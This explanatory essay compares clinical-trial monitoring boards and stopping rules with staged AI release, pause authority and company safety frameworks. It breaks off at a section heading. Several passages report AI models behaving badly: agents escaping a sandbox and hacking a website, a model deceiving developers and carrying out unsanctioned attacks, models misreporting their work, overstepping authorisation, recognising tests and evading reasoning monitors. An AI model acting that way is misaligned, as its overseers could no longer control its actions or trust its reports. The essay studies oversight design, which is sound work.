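# Interim monitoring and independent pause authority in staged AI deployment

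## What a trial monitoring board does, and how AI models are released in stages

A monitoring board is a group of outside experts who examine the results of a clinical trial while it is still running and can recommend that it stop. It is usually called a data and safety monitoring board or a data monitoring committee. Companies that build AI models try to limit the damage a new product can do through staged release, in which the developer gives a model to successively larger or less restricted groups of users and decides before each step whether to proceed. Both practices are used because some harms appear only in use and are better found while few people are exposed. They differ in who looks at the results and who can call a halt, and whether a monitoring board could govern a staged release depends on the details of each.

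### The parts of a randomised trial

A randomised trial measures what a treatment does by letting chance decide who gets it. Investigators recruit participants, and a random sequence sends each of them either to the treatment or to a control group, that is, comparable people who do not get it. Because chance formed the groups, they should be alike on average in everything except the treatment. If one group then fares worse by more than luck would explain, the investigators can blame the treatment. The control group need not go without care. Where a standard treatment exists there is often an ethical case against giving anyone a placebo, as Stata's *Introduction to group sequential designs* notes, and the control group gets the standard treatment instead. (Many ethicists also require equipoise, meaning that experts are unsure which group will do better.)

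The endpoint is the outcome that investigators measure and compare between the groups. The protocol is the document that fixes all of this before the first participant joins.

One current trial has an AI system as its treatment. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for testing a chatbot on patients who have gone home after heart bypass surgery at a hospital in Kochi, India. The investigators plan to enrol 800 patients. Half will check in with the chatbot every day for about 24 days and wear a heart monitor, while a nurse acts on the alerts. The other half will get the usual follow-up and a few scripted telephone calls. The endpoint is any unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of the operation, which happens to about 10.7% of bypass patients at this hospital. If the intervention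 halves that rate, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The investigators may not change the language model during the trial without approval from an ethics committee.

### What the board sees, and who decides

The standard American account of these boards is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator. Some trials had boards by the early 1960s. In 1967 an advisory group to the National Institutes of Health proposed making them formal, arguing that people who design and run a trial may not read its early results objectively. The members are mostly clinicians, with at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. The company, agency or university responsible for the trial (the sponsor) generally appoints them.

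A monitoring board usually has three to nine members and meets once or twice a year, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington course slides. The FDA lets the frequency depend on how fast patients enrol, how fast events occur and how risky the treatment seems. A board can also call an extra meeting if a safety problem seems to be emerging. In the chatbot trial, the board will start with a safety review of the first 15 participants, then review the data when enrolment reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of the target.

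Each such look at the results of an unfinished trial is an interim analysis. The report the board receives often has two parts. The open part, which the sponsor may read, pools all participants and covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality. The closed part separates the outcomes by group. Normally only the board and the statistician who prepared it see this part, because a sponsor who knew which way the results were leaning might change the trial in response. The FDA thinks the board should know which group got which treatment, since it cannot otherwise weigh benefit against risk.

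Separating adverse events by group helps a board judge whether the treatment caused them. The FDA gives the example of a trial of a diabetes drug. People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so a single heart attack in the trial is not evidence against the drug, but an excess in the treated group over the control group can be. A list of adverse events that doesn't show which group each belongs to is rarely useful to a board.

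After reviewing the data, the board can recommend stopping the trial or taking a milder step, which could be excluding the patients most at risk, changing the dose, screening people beforehand, or warning those already enrolled. For trials too short for ordinary meetings, the FDA suggests building in pauses so that the board can review the data from one batch of participants before the next batch enrols. These pauses are the closest thing in trial practice to a staged release.

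The board only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. The sponsor almost always accepts the board's recommendation, according to the University of Washington slides, which offer this as a rule of thumb without figures. The board therefore lacks pause authority in the strict sense, which is the power to make a trial or rollout stop, not just a right to advise or publish. Some trials make the advice harder to ignore. In a bowel-cancer trial whose protocol appeared as *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, a steering committee of investigators makes the final decision, but it must inform the ethics committee whenever it departs from the board's advice. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing protocols, investigators state beforehand who will see the interim results and who will make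 the final decision to stop.

Most trials have no monitoring board, and the FDA does not recommend one for them. It does recommend one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The agency's draft replacement for its guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), had not taken effect as of July 2026.

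### Why the stopping rules come first

A stopping rule is a condition, written in advance, for halting a trial. The bowel-cancer trial ends after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those in the experimental group get through the complete operation, or if major complications are at least 20% higher in that group than in the control group. Under Salini and colleagues' rule for their chatbot, the board will recommend suspending the system if the first review finds serious, unforeseen harm that the system probably caused. Their example is two or more patients who die, or whose condition becomes life-threatening, because the AI-guided triage was late or wrong.

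One reason to write such rules early is that people who have already seen the results can talk themselves into a convenient threshold. The other is a mathematical difficulty that statisticians call the problem of repeated looks.

Suppose that a treatment does nothing whatever. Investigators commonly treat a difference between the groups as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With a single look at the end, the risk of a false alarm is then 5%. But if they look five times at equal intervals, and stop as soon as any look passes the 5% test, the risk is 14.2%. The slides from the University of Washington give 19.3% for ten looks and 24.8% for twenty, and anyone who went on looking for ever would be certain to find a "difference" in the end. Each look gives chance another opportunity. Five wholly separate tests would be worse still, at 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.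 The true figure is lower because each look includes all the data from the looks before it. (The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives about 19% for five looks, which is really the figure for ten.)

The remedy is to fix the number and timing of the looks in the protocol and to require stronger evidence at each one. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson, a British statistician, with presenting this in a form doctors could use, a two-page note with a small table. With ten looks, each test must use a 1.07% significance level to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Later schemes vary the threshold over time. The popular O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it extremely strict at first, when a few patients can produce a freak result, and relaxes it almost to the ordinary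 level by the end.

A trial of the drug AZT in pregnant women with HIV shows how the method works. The investigators planned to enrol 636 mothers and their babies. When they knew the HIV status of 363 babies, 13 in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and this gap was about four standard errors wide. That is well above the 2.8 or so that an O'Brien–Fleming rule requires at roughly that point in a trial. The board recommended ending enrolment, and the investigators offered AZT to the women on placebo.

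A board also uses judgment beyond the rule. If a drug's benefit crosses the stopping boundary just as a new safety concern appears, the FDA expects the board to reconsider before it recommends stopping. The agency also considers it usually right to require less proof of harm than of benefit. Many harms are ones nobody thought to write a rule for, so boards see summaries of every kind of adverse event, with the warning that comparing dozens of kinds produces false alarms. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* describes a trial whose investigators decline to write an exact rule because they hold that nobody can specify precisely what counts as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Their board works from a rough guide of three standard errors on a major outcome. That threshold is high enough that the number of interim analyses hardly matters, and they therefore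 propose no fixed schedule.

### Staged release of AI models

OpenAI made the term familiar in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from the smallest in February to the largest in November, and watched for misuse between releases. Developers now vary the audience more often than the size of the model. Releases from 2025 illustrate the five usual steps.

The first stage is internal use by the developer's staff. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of ability for months. The second stage is use by trusted testers, who are outsiders picked by the developer. Google gave Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of its Gemini 2.5 model, to such a group in May 2025, and said it wanted more safety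 tests and expert opinion before releasing it more widely. The third stage is limited access. In August 2025 Google opened Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan, with a daily cap on prompts.

General access means that anyone can sign up. OpenAI took this step with GPT-5 in the same month, for both free and paying ChatGPT users. The last step is to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. OpenAI did this in August 2025 too, with two models called gpt-oss, after postponing their release for further safety tests.

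Few models go through all five steps, and many stop at the fourth. In each case the developer decided when to move on to the next group, based on evidence it had gathered or commissioned itself. Publishing the weights is the developer's last such decision, because control then passes to anyone who has a copy.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the fullest account of how developers could respond if trouble appears after a release step, though it is a proposal, not a description of what companies do. It lists five kinds of response: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. It also calls for developers to decide in advance what would trigger each response and who has the authority to order it, which is close to asking for a stopping rule.

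In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists then discover such agents being used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company's security team takes the matter to the chief information security officer and restores the old limit, with exemptions for customers such as emergency services. Some months later, with new safeguards in place, the company lifts the limit again. Government agencies learn of these events, but only company employees make the decisions. The proposal also covers only models that the developer runs on its own servers or otherwise controls. O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models.

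The table pairs the parts of a trial with their nearest counterparts in a rollout and marks what is missing.

| Part of a trial | In a trial | Nearest counterpart in an AI rollout | Missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fixes the groups, endpoint, looks and stopping rules before anyone enrols | The developer's release plan and safety policy, which it can revise along the way | **Partly:** no stopping rule that binds the developer |
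| Participants | A planned number of people who consent to an experiment | The users admitted at each step, who accept terms of service | **Partly:** no consent to an experiment |
| Control group | Comparable people, chosen by chance, who do not get the treatment | People without access, whom nobody chose by chance | **Missing** |
| Endpoint | One main outcome, named in advance | Test scores, complaints and reports of misuse | **Missing:** no agreed outcome |
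| Interim look | Scheduled comparison of the groups | The developer's continuous monitoring of use | **Partly:** no comparison and no fixed schedule |
| Board | Outside experts who see results that the sponsor does not | The developer's own safety or security staff | **Missing:** no independent group with privileged access to the results |
| Halt | The sponsor stops the trial, usually on the board's advice | Anything from blocking a user to full shutdown, at the developer's choice | Present for models on the developer's servers; **missing** for open weights |
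| Restart | Investigation, then ethics approval of any change to the protocol | Repair of the model and return of service | **Partly:** no outside approval; no counterpart for open weights |

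## The case for an independent board with written stopping rules

A developer could fill two of the gaps between a trial and an AI rollout without new science. It could accept a stopping rule it cannot revise, and it could let outsiders see its evidence and order a halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for such an arrangement. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of review they recommend. The case rests on three claims: people find it harder to bend a rule they wrote before the results came in, outsiders do not share the developer's interest in going ahead, and a power to stop achieves something a right to warn does not.

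### Why a written rule, an outsider and a power to stop

Medical investigators write down what counts as a pass before a trial starts because otherwise, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed". They draw the same lesson from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices reach a level the exchange set earlier, when everyone was calm.

AI developers already publish numerical thresholds, but these are not yet stopping rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's policy, which allows a model's release only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the policy adds that the expected benefits of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so a model can fail the test and still be released. The policy contains no procedure for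 withdrawing a released model and no threshold at which development would stop. Published thresholds can also be lenient, as the same developer will accept a model that is dishonest in just under half the cases on a test called MASK.

Trial boards make exceptions to their rules too, and the FDA expects them to. But a board gains nothing by making an exception, whereas a developer gets to launch its product. The argument for using outsiders rests on this difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after Boeing had done much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, contrasts AI companies, which test their products in private, with drug companies, which must test theirs under a framework set by the FDA.

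Drug trials are a little less independent than this contrast implies. Drug companies pay for their own trials and generally appoint the monitoring board. But they don't see the results by treatment group while the trial is running, and they don't decide whether the drug may go on sale. This limited independence seems worth having, but it isn't the same as having an outsider run the tests.

An AI board with the power to stop a deployment would have more authority than trial boards do. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. A right to audit, publish or recommend is not enough. Most trial monitoring boards lack control by this definition because they only advise, but sponsors nearly always follow their advice. One likely reason is that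 a sponsor who ignored its board would still have to answer to an ethics committee and, later, to the regulator deciding whether to approve the drug. The developer of a general chatbot usually answers to neither. If trial boards' advice works because of these institutions, a board that could only advise an AI developer would be weaker than a trial board, and its supporters have good reason to ask for the power to stop a deployment. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, along with the company's full board, has the power to delay a release, The Decoder reported.

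### A supervisor inside the laboratory

Rosenbacke and colleagues take most of their design from banking. A bank supervisor works inside the bank, but the state or an industry levy pays the supervisor's salary. Everyone knows beforehand how a dispute will escalate, from a question to a warning to an order, and finally the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work in the company with an employee's access. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the promise, but say that these evaluators lack the separate pay, agreed escalation steps and power to act that make bank supervision work.

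Under their proposal, each of the leading laboratories would have a supervisory team on the premises. A pooled fund, to which all participating laboratories contribute, would pay it, so that no laboratory pays its own checkers. A concern would go to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the company's board, then to an independent body outside, with a time limit at each step. One person, who does not report to the chief executive and whom the laboratory cannot dismiss, would hold the power to stop. It would cover a short published list of actions:

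- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, which is a sealed-off test environment.

These are mostly steps that a laboratory has not yet taken. The list does not include withdrawing a model from people who already use it. The supervisor could therefore hold up the next stage of a staged release, much as a trial board can recommend closing enrolment, but could not order a rollback, the replacement of a released model with an earlier version. This omission is surprising because the stated reason for the design is the need to reverse bad decisions.

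The supervisor would need rules too. Rosenbacke and colleagues list what a contract should settle: what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts, how the laboratory can appeal quickly, and who may override it, with every override published under a name. They also want the supervisor to record decisions *not* to act, because of what happened at Credit Suisse. The Swiss bank regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

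The proposal is less clear about the independent body at the top of the ladder. The body would have five to seven members on fixed three-year terms, none from a laboratory it judges. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its money, so it would need at least five funders before it could open. One passage limits the body to judging whether laboratories have given proper public answers about who holds control, with no power to stop anything. Elsewhere, the proposal has it define what counts as a completed safety review and makes it the only body that can prolong an emergency stop. This second role needs far more technical staff than a panel of seven could provide.

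A supervisor can check only what somebody has written down, so the proposal also includes a record of every consequential decision, written before anyone acts on the decision. The record would name who made the decision, who supplied the evidence and who objected. It would also state what the objections were and whether the decision could still be reversed. The supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names.

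Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how these arrangements fail when a company adopts them only partly. Staff may log an objection only after the decision, so the record shows a dissent that could not have changed anything. Or the record may be complete but have no consequences, in which case "the name is decoration". A company may rename its evaluator a supervisor and change nothing else. It may let the exceptions to the supervisor's access grow until they cover the parts that matter, or agree to a list of triggers drafted so that nothing ever sets them off. It may keep control of hiring and the contract. They propose the same test for all of these failures, which is to ask "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

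### Two clocks and a completion rule

Even a supervisor with every formal power is no use if each model is obsolete before anyone finishes examining it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish two numbers for each new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set beforehand. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They refer to checking rather than understanding because a review can be finished, which may not be true of understanding.

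Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months, and its one review team needs six months to check each. After two years, the laboratory has built six models and the team has checked three. After three years, the laboratory has built nine and the team has checked five. The paper calls this kind of backlog review debt, meaning that a company trains or releases the next model before anyone has properly assessed the open questions about the last. The paper does not claim that checking must be faster than building, or that any particular ratio is dangerous.

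The completion rule is the part of the proposal that would force a pause. The laboratory publishes in advance what it must finish before taking the next consequential step. The list might include certain evaluations, a review of any serious incidents, and the resolution "or explicit acceptance" of known uncertainties. Allowing acceptance leaves a large loophole, since a company in a hurry can accept a great deal. As a safeguard, the supervisor verifies whether the laboratory has met the conditions and publishes any override. The proposal acknowledges that such rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" into deciding what should trigger a pause and whether that has happened.

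A trial continues unless its results cross a boundary, so someone has to find evidence of harm before it stops. Under a completion rule, the rollout cannot proceed until the review is done, even if nobody has shown harm. This is an advantage where harm is slow to appear or hard to trace. But the rule only tests whether people have completed the review, so a model could satisfy it and still injure its users. Rosenbacke and colleagues name no endpoint, so their design would need a separate stopping rule, based on what happens to users, before it could serve the same function as a trial board.

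The clocks can also give misleading results. A laboratory can start the building clock late or stop it early, so the proposal would have the supervisor keep both clocks and retain the raw logs. A team can declare its review complete on time without having understood the system. Whoever drafts the completion criteria can define them so narrowly that they exclude inconvenient uncertainties. Readers may also mistake a good ratio for a sign of safety, although a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent".

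None of the stops would take effect soon. For now, the proposal asks laboratories only to say publicly who holds each power, keep their decision records, and publish their two clocks and completion rule. The power to stop would come later, by contract, and would bind laboratories only once a set number had signed, because a stop that bound one company would give its rivals the lead. Legislation would follow. The proposal notes that American bank supervision developed in a similar order. New York's banks first policed one another through their clearing house, which inspected members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them, and legislation came later.

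A contract has obvious weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. A laboratory facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the project abroad. When a model's weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. The paper also says that its fifty historical precedents, from football referees to quarantine, illustrate the principles but do not show that the measures would work for AI. That seems right, since the proposal is a careful argument from analogy and no laboratory has yet tried its most important part.

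### Pause protocols for a single state project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes in more detail what happens in the hours after somebody calls a halt. It considers a hypothetical in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, and runs it as one project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether that would be wise.

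Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run with the help of only one other person, a designated contact who carries out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the person who called the halt would have to justify it in a report to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would reach the project's board and a senior official of the executive branch several hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say on whether to extend the pause or resume training. The President could also order an immediate halt.

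To resume, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe to run in a particular setting. Nuclear regulators already require something similar of reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would also require a safety case at routine checkpoints: before training starts, between the main phases of training, before staff begin to use the model, and whenever the model gains access to new systems or data. Each time, a supermajority would have to vote in favour. Congress would make these decisions binding. The board would therefore have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, on which it is partly based, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but may reject.

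One objection is that a saboteur could halt the project by pretending to be worried. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would decide quickly. The choice between the two depends on how fast a dangerous model could get out of control. If it might take only hours or minutes, even a short review is too slow, and safety requires tolerating some sabotage. The disruption should be small, because a halt of more than an hour needs senior approval.

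Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary". But if restarting requires a safety case that no one can build, a pause has no end, and the pressure to relax the requirement will grow the longer it lasts. A state project could perhaps withstand that pressure better than a company, since it would have only foreign rivals. The protocols deal with training and internal use. A company releasing a model to the public could copy the quick halt and the slower review, but it would lack the monopoly that makes a long pause feasible.

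### Where the design already exists

Medical researchers have written independent monitoring into trials of AI systems. In Salini and colleagues' trial of a chatbot for heart-surgery patients, an independent board will see the two groups' results separately at each scheduled review. The researchers define two kinds of AI failure in advance. In the first, the system raises no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or an unplanned return to hospital. In the second, it raises a run of high-risk alerts that no problem with the patient, the equipment or the diagnosis can explain. The board will examine these errors to judge whether they come from the model, poor data or the way people use the system.

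The protocol also illustrates how little an early look can show. If 361 patients in each group complete the trial and the chatbot halves readmissions as the investigators hope, there will be about 19 readmissions in the chatbot group and 39 in the other. When a quarter of the patients have joined, the board might be comparing five with ten, a gap that chance could easily produce. Two cases are enough to trigger the rule about deaths and life-threatening deterioration, which does not depend on such comparisons. The investigators planned to recruit from August 2026 to September 2027 and expect to publish in early 2028, so the trial cannot yet provide evidence of how well the arrangement works.

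Some trials have written stopping rules but no independent board. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* is the protocol for one such trial, with anxious elite athletes. The investigators appoint no monitoring committee because the trial is small and runs at one site, and the coaching is non-invasive and lasts only four weeks. They will still suspend the trial immediately after certain events, such as a suicide attempt, and cannot resume enrolment until a university review board approves. The principal investigator and the study psychiatrist review the accumulating data themselves, but the power to restart lies outside the research team. For a low-risk product, this arrangement may provide most of what an independent board would, at much less cost.

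Other researchers have borrowed the wider sequence of drug testing, in which a product must pass each phase before the next begins. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed phases for medical AI modelled on those for drugs and devices. More recently, You et al. drew on clinical trials for a pathway to guide healthcare organisations in deploying AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*.

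*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* applies this kind of sequence to software that identifies anatomy during keyhole gallbladder surgery. Researchers first test a locked version of the model on data from other hospitals and later periods. They then run it silently during real operations, without influencing them. Next, they conduct small live studies to see how surgeons use it and how it fails, and only then compare operations with and without it. The closer the software's output comes to an irreversible cut, the stronger the evidence must be. The final comparison is difficult because major bile duct injuries are so rare that detecting a difference will probably require many hospitals and long follow-up.

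These cases are easier than a general AI release in several respects. The heart-surgery chatbot has one use. The investigators know every patient by name, have their hospital records and telephone those in the control group. The outcome is a return to hospital within 30 days, and two clinicians who do not know which group a patient was in will check each possible case. A nurse or doctor reviews the system's output before acting on it. The language model stays frozen throughout the trial, and the investigators have reduced its randomness and restricted its output to set formats. Without such limits, it is hard to specify in a protocol what is being tested, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*).

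A chatbot that accepted those limits would no longer be general-purpose. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Liu and Liu (2026) cite this figure in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* when discussing health chatbots that people use without a clinician. Usually nobody follows up with these people to learn whether the advice helped or hurt them. Liu and Liu propose risk-based certification, adverse event reporting and independent safety evaluation after release. These measures are closer to how regulators monitor a drug already on sale than to how a board monitors a trial.

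## The case for leaving the pause with the developer

Developers already decide whether to release a model and whether to withdraw it. People who would leave these decisions with developers generally want outsiders to inspect the tests, report incidents and publish what they find, but not to have the power to order a halt. They argue that the developer knows the system best and can act within hours, and that developers have shown they will stop.

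Few people in the industry defend leaving the pause with the developer as a permanent arrangement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a leading advocate of outside observers, but in June 2026 he also called for mandatory testing and for the government to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Much of the argument is therefore about what to do until a law exists.

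### Knowledge and speed

A developer has every version of the model, its training logs and the staff who built it. Those staff also use the model before anyone else does, whereas an outsider sees only what the developer chooses to show.

Interpreting the test results also requires judging trade-offs. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within the task it was given and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when the work becomes difficult. A board that saw only a score for overstepping might push the developer towards a model that is safe because it does very little.

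A developer can act quickly because it can restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers without calling a meeting, whereas a trial's monitoring board has to be convened first. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI described monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised, and said that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

Neither argument settles who should hold the power to pause. If outsiders know too little, the developer can give them more access, and what the developer knows depends on which tests it thought to run. OpenAI built one such test after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did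 so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which calls it the company's most aligned model.

Britain's AI Security Institute then tested GPT-6 Astra in its own simulations and got a very different result. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

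Speed helps only if the company acts on what it sees and tells the people affected. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently took weeks to inform officials after its agents got into Australian government medical data. Separating the halt from the restart, as Hastings-Woodhouse's protocols do, can also keep the speed without leaving everything to the developer. Someone inside the company has to order the halt because it must be fast, but the restart can wait for outsiders.

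### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that a developer will stop comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had published the news earlier that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

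Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it gave an honest account of what it had done. Jain said that the model showed a high level of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The two faults are worse together because a user relies on the model's report to learn that it has overstepped. GPT-6.1 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra in some other areas.

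Jain spoke for the company, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, took part. There is no sign that a regulator asked for the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores or the pass mark it missed, which Jain referred to only as a "bar". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, points out that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, adds that no one can tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. If OpenAI used the same scope test as before, on which GPT-6 Astra had overstepped in 0% of cases, even one lapse would have counted as a regression.

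Both academics nonetheless welcomed the decision. Baronchelli found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. (A carmaker, though, answers to a safety regulator that can order a recall.) The decision also put OpenAI at risk of losing customers, as some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects cynics to call it a publicity stunt but doubts that it was one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

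OpenAI said it would train later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults. The halt did not cover the whole generation of models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, gives safety results for a sibling, GPT-6.1 Terra. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

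*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a sign of decline, because tests are less trustworthy when a model recognises them.

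OpenAI thus shelved one model partly because it reported its own actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later it released another model that OpenAI said was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting on its work. The second regression could have been much smaller, or confined to a less serious kind of omission, which might justify the release, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new model met the old standard or OpenAI lowered it.

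No customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw it from anyone. Delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a model that people already depend on, and the episode is not evidence that a developer would withdraw one.

### What company frameworks promise

The safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul contain a kind of stopping rule. Usually, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place against theft and misuse of the model. If it cannot put them in place, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

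Some thresholds are fairly concrete. One of OpenAI's, for AI that speeds up AI research, would be crossed if the company made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Most thresholds use vaguer phrases, such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, December 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. On the commitment to stop when safeguards fall short, four companies shared the top score of 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The table shows the four strongest promises.

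| Company | What it promised | What weakened the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at critical levels of capability | It did not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a released model as a last resort | The wording on released models was softer than the wording on training |
| Meta | To stop development if its safeguards failed | It applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
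| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | The risks had to be "material and unjustifiable", and even then it only might |

Much of what a trial protocol fixes in advance was also missing. Seven of the twelve companies did not commit to a regular schedule of tests. Naver, a South Korean company, was an exception and committed to testing every three months or whenever performance had grown sixfold. Nine companies scored 10% or less on watching for new kinds of risk after release, which is most of a monitoring board's job. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

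The assessment measured what companies' frameworks commit them to, and several frameworks have probably changed since. Companies may act differently from what they commit to, and can be more careful than their frameworks require. OpenAI's formal assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra covers abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, but the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra don't belong to any of these categories.

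A company can also be more lenient than outsiders expect. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released it with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. The release did not necessarily break the promise in the table, because such a clause is meant for cases where safeguards are inadequate. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were adequate, while in a trial different people do those tasks.

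### Observers without a veto

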